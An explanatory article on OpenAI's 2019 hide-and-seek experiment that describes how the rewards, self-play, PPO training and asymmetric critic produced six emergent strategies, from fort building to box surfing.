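# Emergent hiding and seeking strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

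## What is the hide-and-seek experiment about?

The hide-and-seek experiment is a 2019 study in which researchers at the AI company OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents learn hide-and-seek by playing against each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues described it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which they released that September and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. The arena held boxes, ramps and walls, and the hiders' only task was to stay out of the seekers' sight. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build forts, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the first four of the six strategies that emerged did not surprise the researchers, who suspected that the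 agents would learn no more. Then the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it across the arena, and the hiders began locking up the boxes too. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker told the magazine, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment allowed some of these strategies. By contrast, agents in *AgentGarten* (2026), which started with a pretrained model's general knowledge, were building shelters and climbing ramps within ten rounds of practice, in a version with one hider and one seeker.

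### Learning from a score

Nobody programmed the forts or the ramps. The agents arrived at them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: actions that lead to more reward become more likely. A hider that happens to stop behind a wall, and so stays out of sight, will stop behind walls a little more often in later games. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the process as a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a number comes back, the reward. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour has the largest expected total

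E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

In hide-and-seek, the hiders as a team receive +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. There is no bonus for touching a box or exploring. Every episode (one complete game) opens with a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward, so dragging a box into a doorway helps the hiders earn reward only later, once the seekers can move and the doorway is shut. This delay is why it matters that the agents learn from the total reward rather than from each reward separately.

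Training changes the policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. In this experiment the policy is a neural network. For example, it takes in a hider's view of a box and an open doorway and outputs a movement or a grab. Policies of this kind usually give each available action a probability, so the same hider in the same room may run left in one game and right in the next. "Strategy", as in "the fort-building strategy", is a looser term for a pattern that an observer sees in what the policy does.

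A hider also needs to practise against seekers that are neither hopeless nor perfect, because it cannot learn which hiding attempts are better if they all succeed or all fail. The usual solution is self-play, in which agents play against current or past versions of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. Baker and colleagues used one current policy for both roles, so the hiders always faced seekers at the same stage of training.

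### One side's gain, the other side's loss

The seekers' reward is the hiders' reward with the sign reversed, so hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. It doesn't fit this definition perfectly, because agents are also penalized for straying too far outside the play area, and OpenAI mentions no matching gain for the other team. A team also isn't really a single player, because each agent acts on its own observations and memory. Still, for most purposes one can treat the game as a contest between two players over a single number.

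That number is easy to read. If all the hiders are out of sight for a fraction p of the scored time, their average reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Hiders who stay hidden three quarters of the time average a reward of +0.5, and their seekers average −0.5. An average of zero means the hiders are in view half the time.

If both sides became as good as the game allows, they would reach what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In hide-and-seek, the hiders would have no better way of hiding from those particular seekers, and the seekers would have no better way of finding those particular hiders. The two sides need not be evenly matched at equilibrium, since one may lose heavily and still have no better strategy.

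The value of the game is the average result when both sides play as well as possible. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, explain that one player can guarantee at least this average gain, and the other can keep the average loss from exceeding it, even if each knows the other's strategy. Players may still randomise, since knowing a strategy means knowing only the probability of each move. A value of +0.2 for the hiders would mean that perfect hiders stay out of sight 60 per cent of the time against perfect seekers.

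A finite two-player zero-sum game can have many Nash equilibria, but they all give the same value, so the "score at equilibrium" is well defined. Etessami (2026) shows this in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. The result rests on a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928.

That value need not be zero, however. It is zero when both players have the same options and payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors, but hiders and seekers have different jobs and only the hiders get a head start. In a small betting game that is one of the first examples in Karlin and Peres, the "Hider" loses two thirds of a coin per round on average when both players play their best.

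### A curriculum without a teacher

The term "autocurricula" in the title of the OpenAI paper comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, an essay that four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind had published six months earlier. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) began by arguing that an agent that learns alone can become only as clever as its environment demands, so researchers have to keep building new environments, which is slow. They called this "the problem problem".

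Their illustration is a solitaire game on a 19-by-19 grid. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible, and the best solution is to line the edge of the board with them. Once a learner has found that solution, it has nothing more to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the grid stays the same and the aim nearly the same, but the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Adding the second player gives the learner as much to learn as adding an enormous number of new environments would.

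An autocurriculum is a sequence of changing tasks that competing learners set one another without a designer. Leibo and colleagues base their own, more general definition on a "challenge", by which they mean a change in how well a policy does relative to the alternatives. Suppose the hiders learn to shut themselves in. The rules and physics stay the same, but running around in the open is now nearly useless for a seeker, and climbing, which used to be a waste of time, might earn reward. The seekers try new things without being told to explore, because they keep following reward and the behaviours that earn it have changed. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

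The idea owes much to biology. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) described how an adaptation in predators changes the selection pressure on prey, whose counter-adaptation then changes the pressure on predators, a process that can escalate out of control. Dawkins and Krebs also argued that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection, and that a race may end in extinction, reach an optimum for one or both sides, or cycle indefinitely.

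The DeepMind essay offers a hypothesis with illustrations, and it does not claim that progress will be endless. In rock-paper-scissors, players in a population that favours rock do better by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, so they keep adapting without improving. Something similar can happen in a rich game if a new generation of learners forgets how to beat an old trick, because the trick can then work again. The usual precaution is to train against a large and varied stock of earlier policies as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues expected play in games with few possible strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, whereas self-play in games as large as chess and Go did seem to keep producing new ideas. The rules of hide-and-seek alone are not enough to predict which of these patterns it will follow.

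The term "autocurriculum" has since widened to include sequences of training tasks that an algorithm designs for the learners, as in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026). The hide-and-seek experiment is an autocurriculum in the older sense, in which new tasks come only from the opponent.

### What "ahead" can mean

The autocurriculum idea explains why a contest between two improving sides keeps changing, but not whether one side ends up ahead. That question is hard to answer partly because "ahead" has at least three meanings.

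The most concrete measure of how the teams are doing is their average reward at one point in training, taken over many episodes between the current hiders and the current seekers. If the hiders average +0.4, they are ahead of those seekers at that point. OpenAI warned that reward is ambiguous when several agents learn at once, because a flat score may mean that both teams are improving evenly or that both have stopped. A rising score is also ambiguous, because the hiders' average goes up if they hide better or if the seekers have forgotten something.

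The score at equilibrium is the value of the game. It depends on the rules, so a longer preparation phase or an arena without ramps might change it, but further training cannot. It is much harder to determine than the score observed in training because, as Zhang and colleagues note, computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games. A score that has levelled off does not prove that the players have reached equilibrium, since both sides may have missed the same strategy. The relevant test is exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a given policy, compared with equilibrium play. A hider whose fort has a gap that no seeker has yet noticed may have an excellent score and a high exploitability.

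People who describe the experiment as a series of moves and counter-moves are usually tracking which side makes the next discovery, not which side is winning. Baker and colleagues caution that a team can discover a new skill without any matching change in its reward. One might even expect discoveries to come from the losing side, because a team that already earns close to +1 has little to gain from changing its policy, while a losing team has a lot to gain from any alternative that works. But a team that loses whatever it tries always receives −1, so it has no signal to learn from.

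The three meanings can easily conflict. For example, hiders at some point in training might stay out of sight 80 per cent of the time, which would put them ahead with a score of +0.6. The rules would still favour the seekers if the value of the game to the hiders were −0.2, meaning that perfect seekers would have at least one hider in view 60 per cent of the time against perfect hiders. The seekers could also be about to make the next discovery, such as how to use a ramp.

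## How was the game built and how were the agents trained?

Baker and colleagues built the game in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how solid objects move and collide. Each episode starts from a new random layout, including the positions of walls and rooms, and has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. The agents can move the boxes and ramps but not the walls or rooms. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and the preparation phase takes up the first 96 (40 per cent).

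### Moving, grabbing and locking

An agent is a sphere that makes three kinds of choice at every step. To move, it picks from a fixed set of strengths how hard to push itself along each of two horizontal directions and how hard to turn. It also chooses whether to grab the closest object, which stays attached until the agent lets go, and whether to lock an object in place. Agents can grab or lock only nearby objects in front of them. They can push themselves even when they are not touching the ground, which is why they could later ride on boxes.

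Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. During the 96-step preparation phase, the hiders can lock any objects they like before the seekers can touch anything. If they lock a box in a doorway, the seekers cannot unlock or move it. But a lone hider securing nine boxes and two ramps would have, on average, fewer than nine steps for each, including travel time.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler "quadrant" arena, mainly for illustration. It has a room in one corner with one or two doors, two boxes inside the room and one ramp. The seekers always start outside the room, and no agent can lock the ramp.

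### What the teams earn

The +1 or −1 at each scored step depends on whether any hider is in view. If even one hider is visible, the whole team loses its reward, and the seekers gain nothing extra by finding a second hider.

Take a game with two hiders and two seekers. For the first 96 steps nobody earns anything. Over the remaining 144, suppose that both hiders are out of sight for 120 steps and that at least one of them is in view for 24. Each hider's total is then

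120 × (+1) + 24 × (−1) = +96,

and each seeker's total is −96. Over the 144 scored steps, that is an average of about +0.67 for the hiders. A perfect game would have earned them +144.

Agents lose 10 points if they leave an 18-metre square. Being hidden rather than seen is worth 2 points a step, so one penalty cancels the benefit of five hidden steps. The researchers had a practical reason to discourage agents from leaving. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the hiders and seekers began their series of inventions only after the researchers had patched a "run-away-forever" exploit.

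This penalty breaks the zero-sum pattern. If one of the seekers in the example strays once, it finishes on −106, while the hiders stay on +96. Individual rewards also don't sum to zero when the teams differ in size, because each agent receives its team's full reward. With three hiders and one seeker, the hiders collect +3 between them at a step in which the seeker loses 1. The rewards cancel out only if one counts each team once, as in the usual plots of "hider reward".

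### What an agent observes

At each step, the simulator gives each agent a list of numbers instead of an image. The list contains the agent's own position and velocity, the positions and velocities of other agents and objects, the sizes of the boxes, which team each agent is on, and how much of the preparation phase remains. Another agent or an object is included only if it is within a 135-degree cone in front of the agent and nothing blocks the line of sight, so a hider that turns its back on a ramp has to remember where the ramp was.

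Each agent also has 30 lidar-like sensors, spaced evenly around it, that measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Walls are not on the list of objects, so the agents presumably detect them with these sensors.

Exact coordinates make the problem much easier. The agents in *AgentGarten* receive only first-person images, and one seeker that jumped from a ramp and fell short of the wall had to work out from these images that the ramp was too far away. The 2019 agents did not have to learn to interpret images, but they started from random weights, so they had to learn everything else, including what happens when they push a box. Because of these differences, comparing *AgentGarten*'s ten rounds with OpenAI's many millions of games does not directly measure which method learns faster.

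### The policy network

One game may have three boxes and the next nine, so the network has to handle a varying number of objects. Baker and colleagues therefore encoded each object separately. The network joins the numbers describing an object to those describing the agent and converts them into an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. It uses one set of weights for all boxes and another for all ramps, so whatever it learns about one box applies to the others. With a fixed slot for each object, it would have to learn separately how to handle the box in each slot.

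The next stage is self-attention, a mechanism best known from language models. For each object, the network computes how relevant every other object is and mixes in their vectors in proportion to that relevance. A box's vector can then reflect that a ramp stands next to it. OpenAI explained that the attention is over objects rather than over time. It skips objects that the agent cannot see. The network then averages the vectors, so the order of the objects makes no difference.

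The average and the agent's own numbers go together through another layer and into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM is the agent's only memory. Separate outputs then give the probabilities for moving, grabbing and locking. The default model has 1.6 million parameters.

Training adjusts the LSTM over stretches of only ten steps at a time, so it does not directly teach an agent to remember a fact for fifty steps. The agent may still learn to do so by retaining the fact over many shorter stretches.

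### From finished games to a better policy

During training, many computers run games in which the agents follow the current policy, and record each agent's observations, actions and rewards. They cut these records into windows of 160 steps and estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. The training algorithm then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

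"Better than expected" requires an expectation, which comes from a second network, the critic. The critic predicts the total discounted reward that an agent will collect from a given moment on. If V(s) is this prediction in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a there, the advantage of the action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the agent would usually do in that situation.

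Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it. The simplest estimate compares the critic's predictions before and after a single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Suppose that a hider locks a box in a doorway during the preparation phase. The reward at that step is zero, but if the critic predicted a total of 20 before the lock and predicts 26 after it, then with the researchers' discount factor of γ = 0.998, δ is 0.998 × 26 − 20, or about +5.9. The hider gets credit for the lock long before the seekers start moving. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) presents this early credit as the main benefit of a critic, and describes the delay between an action and its effect on reward as a key difficulty of reinforcement learning.

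The weakness of δ is that it is only as good as the critic. One could instead add up all the rewards that actually followed the action and subtract the critic's prediction. That estimate does not depend on the critic being right, but it is very noisy, because it also reflects everything else that happened in the rest of the game. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, is a compromise:

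Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the single-step comparison remains, and at 1, the sum reduces to the actual discounted rewards minus the prediction. Baker and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

With these settings, discounting alone leaves a reward 96 steps away with about 83 per cent of its value. In the advantage estimate, however, the weight shrinks by a factor of γλ, about 0.948, at every step, so an error in the critic's prediction 96 steps later has a weight of only 0.6 per cent. A hider that builds a good barricade at the very start of the game therefore gets almost no credit directly from the resulting reward. The credit has to come through the critic, which must first learn to predict higher reward when a hider is in a closed room. Training shifts the critic's predictions towards what later steps reveal, and over many updates the higher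 prediction spreads back from the scored part of the game to the moment when the hider locks the box.

### Keeping each update small

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm as a way to make several updates from the same batch of experience. Reusing experience is risky because the advantages describe the policy that played those games, so they become a less reliable guide to what the policy should do as it changes.

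PPO tracks the change with a ratio of probabilities,

l(θ) = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where π_old is the policy that played the games and π_θ is the one in training. If an agent used to grab a box with a probability of 10 per cent in some situation and now does so with a probability of 12 per cent, the ratio is 1.2. Training then maximizes

L = E[ min( l(θ)Â, clip(l(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ) ].

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. In hide-and-seek, ε was 0.2. Suppose the grab started with a probability of 10 per cent. If its advantage was positive, raising the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 12 per cent. If its advantage was negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 8 per cent.

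Taking the minimum in the formula lets PPO correct changes in the wrong direction. If an update accidentally makes a good action much less likely, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective includes the full loss and training pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore affects large changes only when they seem to be improvements.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, although a single task made the average negative. Each task had only one learner, so the results show that clipping stabilizes training in general but don't establish that it is the best choice when opponents are also changing.

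The clip limits how much behaviour can change in one round of training, but changes can add up over many rounds. If agents do something 1 per cent of the time and that share grows by a fifth every round, it passes 50 per cent after 22 rounds. A rare accident can therefore become standard behaviour fairly quickly, as long as it keeps working.

Baker and colleagues kept a buffer of 320,000 chunks of play, each ten steps long. Each round of training made 60 small updates, each using a batch of 64,000 chunks (640,000 steps). Together, the updates used enough data for twelve passes through the buffer. Each chunk was used in at most four rounds, so that the data stayed close to what the current policy would do. Runs with batches of 16,000 chunks or fewer never reached the stage where hiders lock the ramps away.

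The claim that the agents had no incentive to explore needs a slight qualification, because the training objective (though not the game's reward) included a small entropy bonus, which favours policies whose choices remain somewhat random. This keeps an agent trying different actions, but it does not favour moving a box over turning on the spot.

OpenAI trained the agents with the same algorithms and infrastructure it had used for OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the video game Dota 2, and for Dactyl, its robot hand. The infrastructure, a system named Rapid, is not public. *SRL* (2023) describes a training system that reproduced the first four stages of the experiment with the same environment, network and PPO settings. The paper could compare the system's speed only with OpenAI's published figures, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used.

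### One set of weights for both roles

A single policy plays both hiders and seekers. Each agent's observations include its role, so the policy can learn to respond to a nearby ramp differently as a hider than as a seeker. The agents cannot send each other messages, so two hiders who close off a room together can coordinate only through what each observes.

Because the agents share weights, what one agent learns is available to all of them after the next update. Some of it probably also carries over between roles, since dragging a box works the same way for seekers and hiders. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own weights, all six stages of strategy still appeared, but the agents needed more games to reach them.

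The shared network makes it easier to study which side gains, because neither side has a larger network or a better learning algorithm. If one team stays ahead, the reason must be the rules or how hard each role's strategies are to discover. Hiders do get more practice, though, because they can act in all 240 steps of a game and seekers in only 144.

Baker and colleagues do not describe training the agents against saved earlier policies, the usual precaution against forgetting, so they seem not to have used it.

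### A critic with access to the whole arena

The policy uses what its agent can see and remember, while the critic receives the full state of the game, including everything behind walls and behind the agent. The critic is used only to evaluate actions during training, so the agents play without it and get no unfair help from the extra information.

Giving the critic the whole state makes its judgements less noisy. For example, a hider in a closed room can't see outside. It can expect a total reward of +80 from then on if the ramps are locked, but −40 if a seeker is already dragging one to the wall. If the two cases are equally likely, a critic limited to the hider's view can do no better than predict +20. Whatever the hider does next, even just turning around, will then look 60 points better than expected in one case and 60 points worse in the other. A critic that receives the whole state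 predicts +80 or −40, so it correctly gives turning around no credit or blame.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) formalized this intuition by deriving bounds on a learner's error after a finite amount of training, with and without the full state in the critic. Giving the critic the full state removes the error terms caused by aliasing, which occurs when an agent's memory is the same in situations that call for different beliefs about the world. This changes how fast the learner approaches the best policy, but not which policy is best. The proof covers a single learner with a linear critic, so it supports the principle but does not predict how much the 2019 agents should have gained from a full-state critic.

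A critic also needs information beyond the current state of the game. Two games can reach the same arrangement of boxes and agents by different routes, and agents with different memories will then act differently. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that a critic that receives only the state assigns such games the same value, which can push the policy in a slightly wrong direction. They trained a simulated drone to catch another using its camera, and compared critics with and without access to the pursuer's memory. Access to the memory made little difference in an open arena, but the critic that had it did slightly better when a wall could hide the evader. The hide-and-seek critic had its own LSTM, which should have reduced this problem.

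Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, found that giving the critic a few well-chosen pieces of hidden information can work as well as giving it the full state, and sometimes better. How far these results carry over to hide-and-seek is uncertain because the opponents there are also learning. Louette and colleagues explicitly leave that case to future work. The most direct evidence is still a comparison by Baker and colleagues, in which agents never got beyond using ramps when their critic lacked the same information as the policy.

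## Which strategies appeared, and in what order?

The agents went through six stages during training, each beginning with a new dominant strategy. Both teams changed strategy in the first stage, and after that the hiders and seekers took turns changing theirs. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives approximate timings for the stages from fort building to box surfing, in episodes since the start of training. The timing for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine.

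| Stage | Who changes | What they do | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | Shut themselves in with locked boxes | About 25 million episodes |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Climb into the fort over a ramp | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
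| Box surfing | Seekers | Ride a box from a locked ramp to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box they don't need for the fort | 458 million |

The journalist Benson reported in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the run of nearly 500 million games took five days, with about 4,000 games in progress at any time. At that rate, a 240-step game lasted about three and a half seconds.

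### From running to building

In the earliest games the agents moved about, sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards. They then learned what Baker and colleagues describe as crude fleeing and chasing. This was an easy improvement because it needed no objects and agents could start earning reward within a step or two by chance, as when a hider slipped behind a wall or a seeker turned towards a hider and followed it.

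Once the seekers could chase, running became a poor way to stay hidden, because a hider in the open has to keep a wall between itself and every seeker for 144 steps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building closed shelters, which work however fast the seekers are. They pushed boxes together or against existing walls and locked the boxes in place, which kept the seekers from dragging them away.

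Building forts is harder to discover than running away because most of the steps bring no reward on their own. A hider that has closed three sides of a shelter can still be seen through the fourth. The random layouts probably helped, since some of them contain a room that a single box can close. A hider could close such a room by accident long before it could build a shelter from several boxes.

### Ramps, and how the hiders dealt with them

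Seekers earned no reward by running when the hiders were in a locked fort. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump over the wall.

Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) explain in *AutoDIME*, a later OpenAI study of a similar game, why such a skill can take so long to learn. An agent has to discover by chance that handling an object in a certain way gives it an advantage, and this happens less often in larger arenas. The seeker's reward changes only after it has moved a ramp all the way to the wall and climbed it, so moving the ramp most of the way doesn't help.

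The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to learn to counter the seekers' use of ramps. They moved the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and locked them there. Distance matters as much as the lock, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp, and one locked beside the fort would give them a permanent way in. *SRL*, which reproduced this stage, describes the hiders as locking all the ramps before building their shelter.

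The intervals add up to about 110 million episodes before ramp defence began. In a comparison of training scales, Baker and colleagues report that their default model took 132.3 million episodes to reach the same stage. These are separate measurements, and a stage has no sharp beginning, so the number depends on which runs one looks at and how common the new behaviour must be to count.

Ramp defence seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and Baker and colleagues believed it would be the last stage. No new strategy took over for the next 270 million episodes, more than half of the training. If they had stopped at 300 million, they would have reported four stages and had good reason to think there were no more. But the hiders' policy was exploitable the whole time, because the game's physics had allowed box surfing from the start.

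### How box surfing works

To surf, the seekers used the ramps that the hiders had locked. They could no longer move them, but they could bring something to them:

1. A seeker finds a box that the hiders have left unlocked and drags it to a locked ramp at the edge of the play area.
2. It climbs the ramp and gets onto the box. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp.
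3. It grabs the box it is standing on.
4. It pushes itself towards the hiders' shelter, and the box moves with it.
5. At the shelter it is already high enough to look over the wall or jump in.

Agents can ride a box because the simulation lets them push themselves while off the ground and keep hold of a grabbed object even when it is under their feet. An agent standing on a box that pushes itself while holding the box therefore takes the box along.

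A person standing on a crate could not glide across a floor like this. To move forwards, they would have to push backwards against the crate with their feet, and for the person and crate together these two forces cancel out. Gripping the crate doesn't help, because it pulls back on the person just as hard. The simulated seeker has no such problem because nothing has to push back when it pushes itself. Its force F acts on the pair from outside, rather like wind on a sail. If the seeker has mass m, the box has mass M and the friction between the box and the floor is f, the two accelerate together at

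a = (F − f) / (m + M).

The box moves whenever the seeker pushes hard enough to overcome friction. Steering the box is no harder than moving on foot, because the seeker can push itself in any horizontal direction.

Seekers could have surfed earlier, but they had no reason to while they could push a ramp straight to the fort. Once hiders defended the ramps, seekers could climb a ramp only away from the fort, and riding a box let them reach the fort without losing that height. They also had little to lose by trying it. Seekers facing a sealed fort lose a point at every step whatever they do, so dragging a box to the far end of the arena loses them nothing more.

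The seekers did not learn to surf on boxes until about 380 million episodes (Quanta Magazine reports almost 390 million), probably because surfing takes a long sequence of actions. A seeker gets no reward for bringing a box to a ramp, or for standing on the box unless the seeker happens to see a hider from there. The box also stays where it is unless the seeker grabs it and pushes at the same time.

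### Locking the boxes

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes they were not going to use, then building their shelter. This stopped seekers from moving a box to a ramp and riding it. The ramps could stay where they were, since climbing one at the edge of the arena doesn't get a seeker into the shelter.

Surf defence appeared at 458 million episodes, some 70 to 80 million after surfing. Ramp defence had appeared only about 10 million episodes after ramp use, although it involves the same two actions, moving and locking. Surf defence may have taken longer because hiders have up to nine boxes to lock in the preparation phase, but only two ramps. The full benefit also comes only when every box is locked, because a seeker needs just one free box to surf. Locking six boxes out of seven makes the seekers search longer but doesn't rule out the attack. Baker and colleagues note that teams of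 one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked everything.

Both times, the hiders learned a defense much faster than the seekers had learned the attack. The seekers needed about 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps and about 270 million to learn to surf. One plausible explanation is that the hiders could apply their fort-building skills to different objects, whereas the seekers had to learn a new series of actions that brought no benefit until the end. A defense learned quickly may still be incomplete, though, and two cases are too few to establish a rule.

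### How the hiders share the work

Hiders have so little time to prepare that it matters whether they can divide the work. Baker and colleagues observed that they often did. When building a shelter, each hider would often bring its own box to the site. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a republished news report, describes a similar division of work in the ramp-defence stage. There often wasn't time for both hiders to look for ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other dealt with the ramps.

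Hiders cannot send messages, so the division must come from differences in where they start and what they see. A policy of going to a nearby box that no teammate is carrying would be enough to send two hiders to different boxes, and the shared team reward favours this behaviour.

Baker and colleagues counted the boxes that hiders locked during the preparation phase while defending against surfing. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

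These gains are far from proportional. Two hiders would lock twice as many boxes as one if each worked as fast as a lone hider and they never got in each other's way. Part of the shortfall may arise because a game with only three or four boxes leaves a second hider little to do. The comparison also doesn't separate good coordination from the advantage of having more hiders. It does show that the hiders weren't all crowding around the same box, as several copies of the same network might.

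### Evidence that the stages are real

The division into stages depends partly on how people interpret selected games, so it helps to have measurements that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Baker and colleagues trained the agents in three independent runs and plotted each run and the average. They recorded the greatest distance any box moved and the greatest distance any ramp moved, both over the game and within the preparation phase. They also counted the locked boxes and ramps at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the episode.

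Measuring the preparation phase separately helps distinguish the hiders' behaviour from the seekers', because only hiders can move during it. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more in that phase. When the seekers learned to use ramps, ramps moved further in the main part of the game. The hiders locked more boxes during preparation when they learned surf defence.

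The statistical evidence for box surfing is weaker. Box movement in the main part of the game rose only slightly when surfing appeared. The distance a box moved also doesn't show whether a seeker rode it or dragged it, and OpenAI itself pointed out that absolute movement leaves out direction. Recorded games clearly show seekers surfing, but the statistics alone would not have revealed it. Three runs are also too few to say how much the timing of each strategy varies, so a figure such as 380 million is best read as a rough position in the sequence. Baker and colleagues are careful to write of "as many as six" strategies.

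Kanitscheider and Edwards used the same approach because the hiders' reward rose and fell too much to show which skills the agents had. They treated an increase in total ramp movement as a sign of ramp use, and an increase in ramp movement during the preparation phase as a sign of ramp defence. In all their runs, the agents soon learned to run and build forts, but with objects placed at random, only 60 per cent of runs went on to ramp use and 25 per cent to ramp defence.

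The order of the early stages has been reproduced more consistently than their timing, both in *SRL* and in *AgentGarten*. In *AgentGarten*, the hider was building shelters by the fourth round (within about 20 games), and the seeker was using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth (within about 50). The shelter came before the ramp even though these agents were pretrained and presumably knew from the start what a ramp is for. This fits the idea that climbing becomes useful only when there is something to climb into, but the *AgentGarten* result comes from a single recorded run.

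### The quadrant version

The early stages are similar in OpenAI's simpler quadrant arena. The agents learn to run and chase, the hiders block the doorways with boxes, and the seekers bring the ramp to the wall of the room and climb in. The hiders then respond differently, by pulling the ramp into the room during the preparation phase and blocking the doorways behind it. No agent can lock the ramp in this arena, so if the hiders left it at the edge, the seekers would fetch it.

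This takes some planning, since the hiders have to fetch the ramp before they seal the room. Kanitscheider and Edwards studied a version in which the hiders also had further to go. They enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres, which more than doubles its area if it is square, and lengthened the game from 80 to 160 steps so that agents had time to cross it. In one of their example games, the hiders drag the ramp inside and barricade the doors, so the seekers can't enter the room or reach the ramp.

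*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used another quadrant game, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and a ramp that agents can lock. The hiders learned both kinds of defence, either moving the ramp into the room or pushing it far from the wall and locking it. Hiders have to keep the ramp in their possession only if they cannot lock it.

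In the main arena, the hiders lock the ramps at the edge, but a seeker can still climb one, which is how surfing begins. In the quadrant arena, the hiders end up shut in a room with the ramp and both boxes, so the seekers have nothing to climb or ride. News accounts of the 2019 experiment often confuse the two arenas and say that the hiders stole the ramps or locked them.

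## What does it take for the sequence to appear?

The agents in the quadrant arena reached only four stages, so two competing teams are not enough to produce the full sequence. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, OpenAI tested which other conditions matter by changing the arena or the training method and checking how far through the sequence the agents got.

### Walls and varied layouts

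Baker and colleagues describe tool use as a difficult exploration problem, because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. They found that varied layouts helped the agents solve it, even though the agents then had to learn to play in many different arenas. To see which kinds of variety mattered, they trained agents in seven versions of the game, always with the same batch size:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
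|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Much of the other variety was unnecessary as long as the arena had random walls. The agents reached all six stages with only one hider and one seeker, and they still did so when every game had the same seven boxes. Without the walls, they reached two fewer stages even when everything else varied. Baker and colleagues don't explain why surfing in particular disappeared.

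With no walls and only one agent per team, the sequence ended after two stages. In two of the three versions, the second stage was cruder, with the hider running away and holding a box between itself and the seeker.

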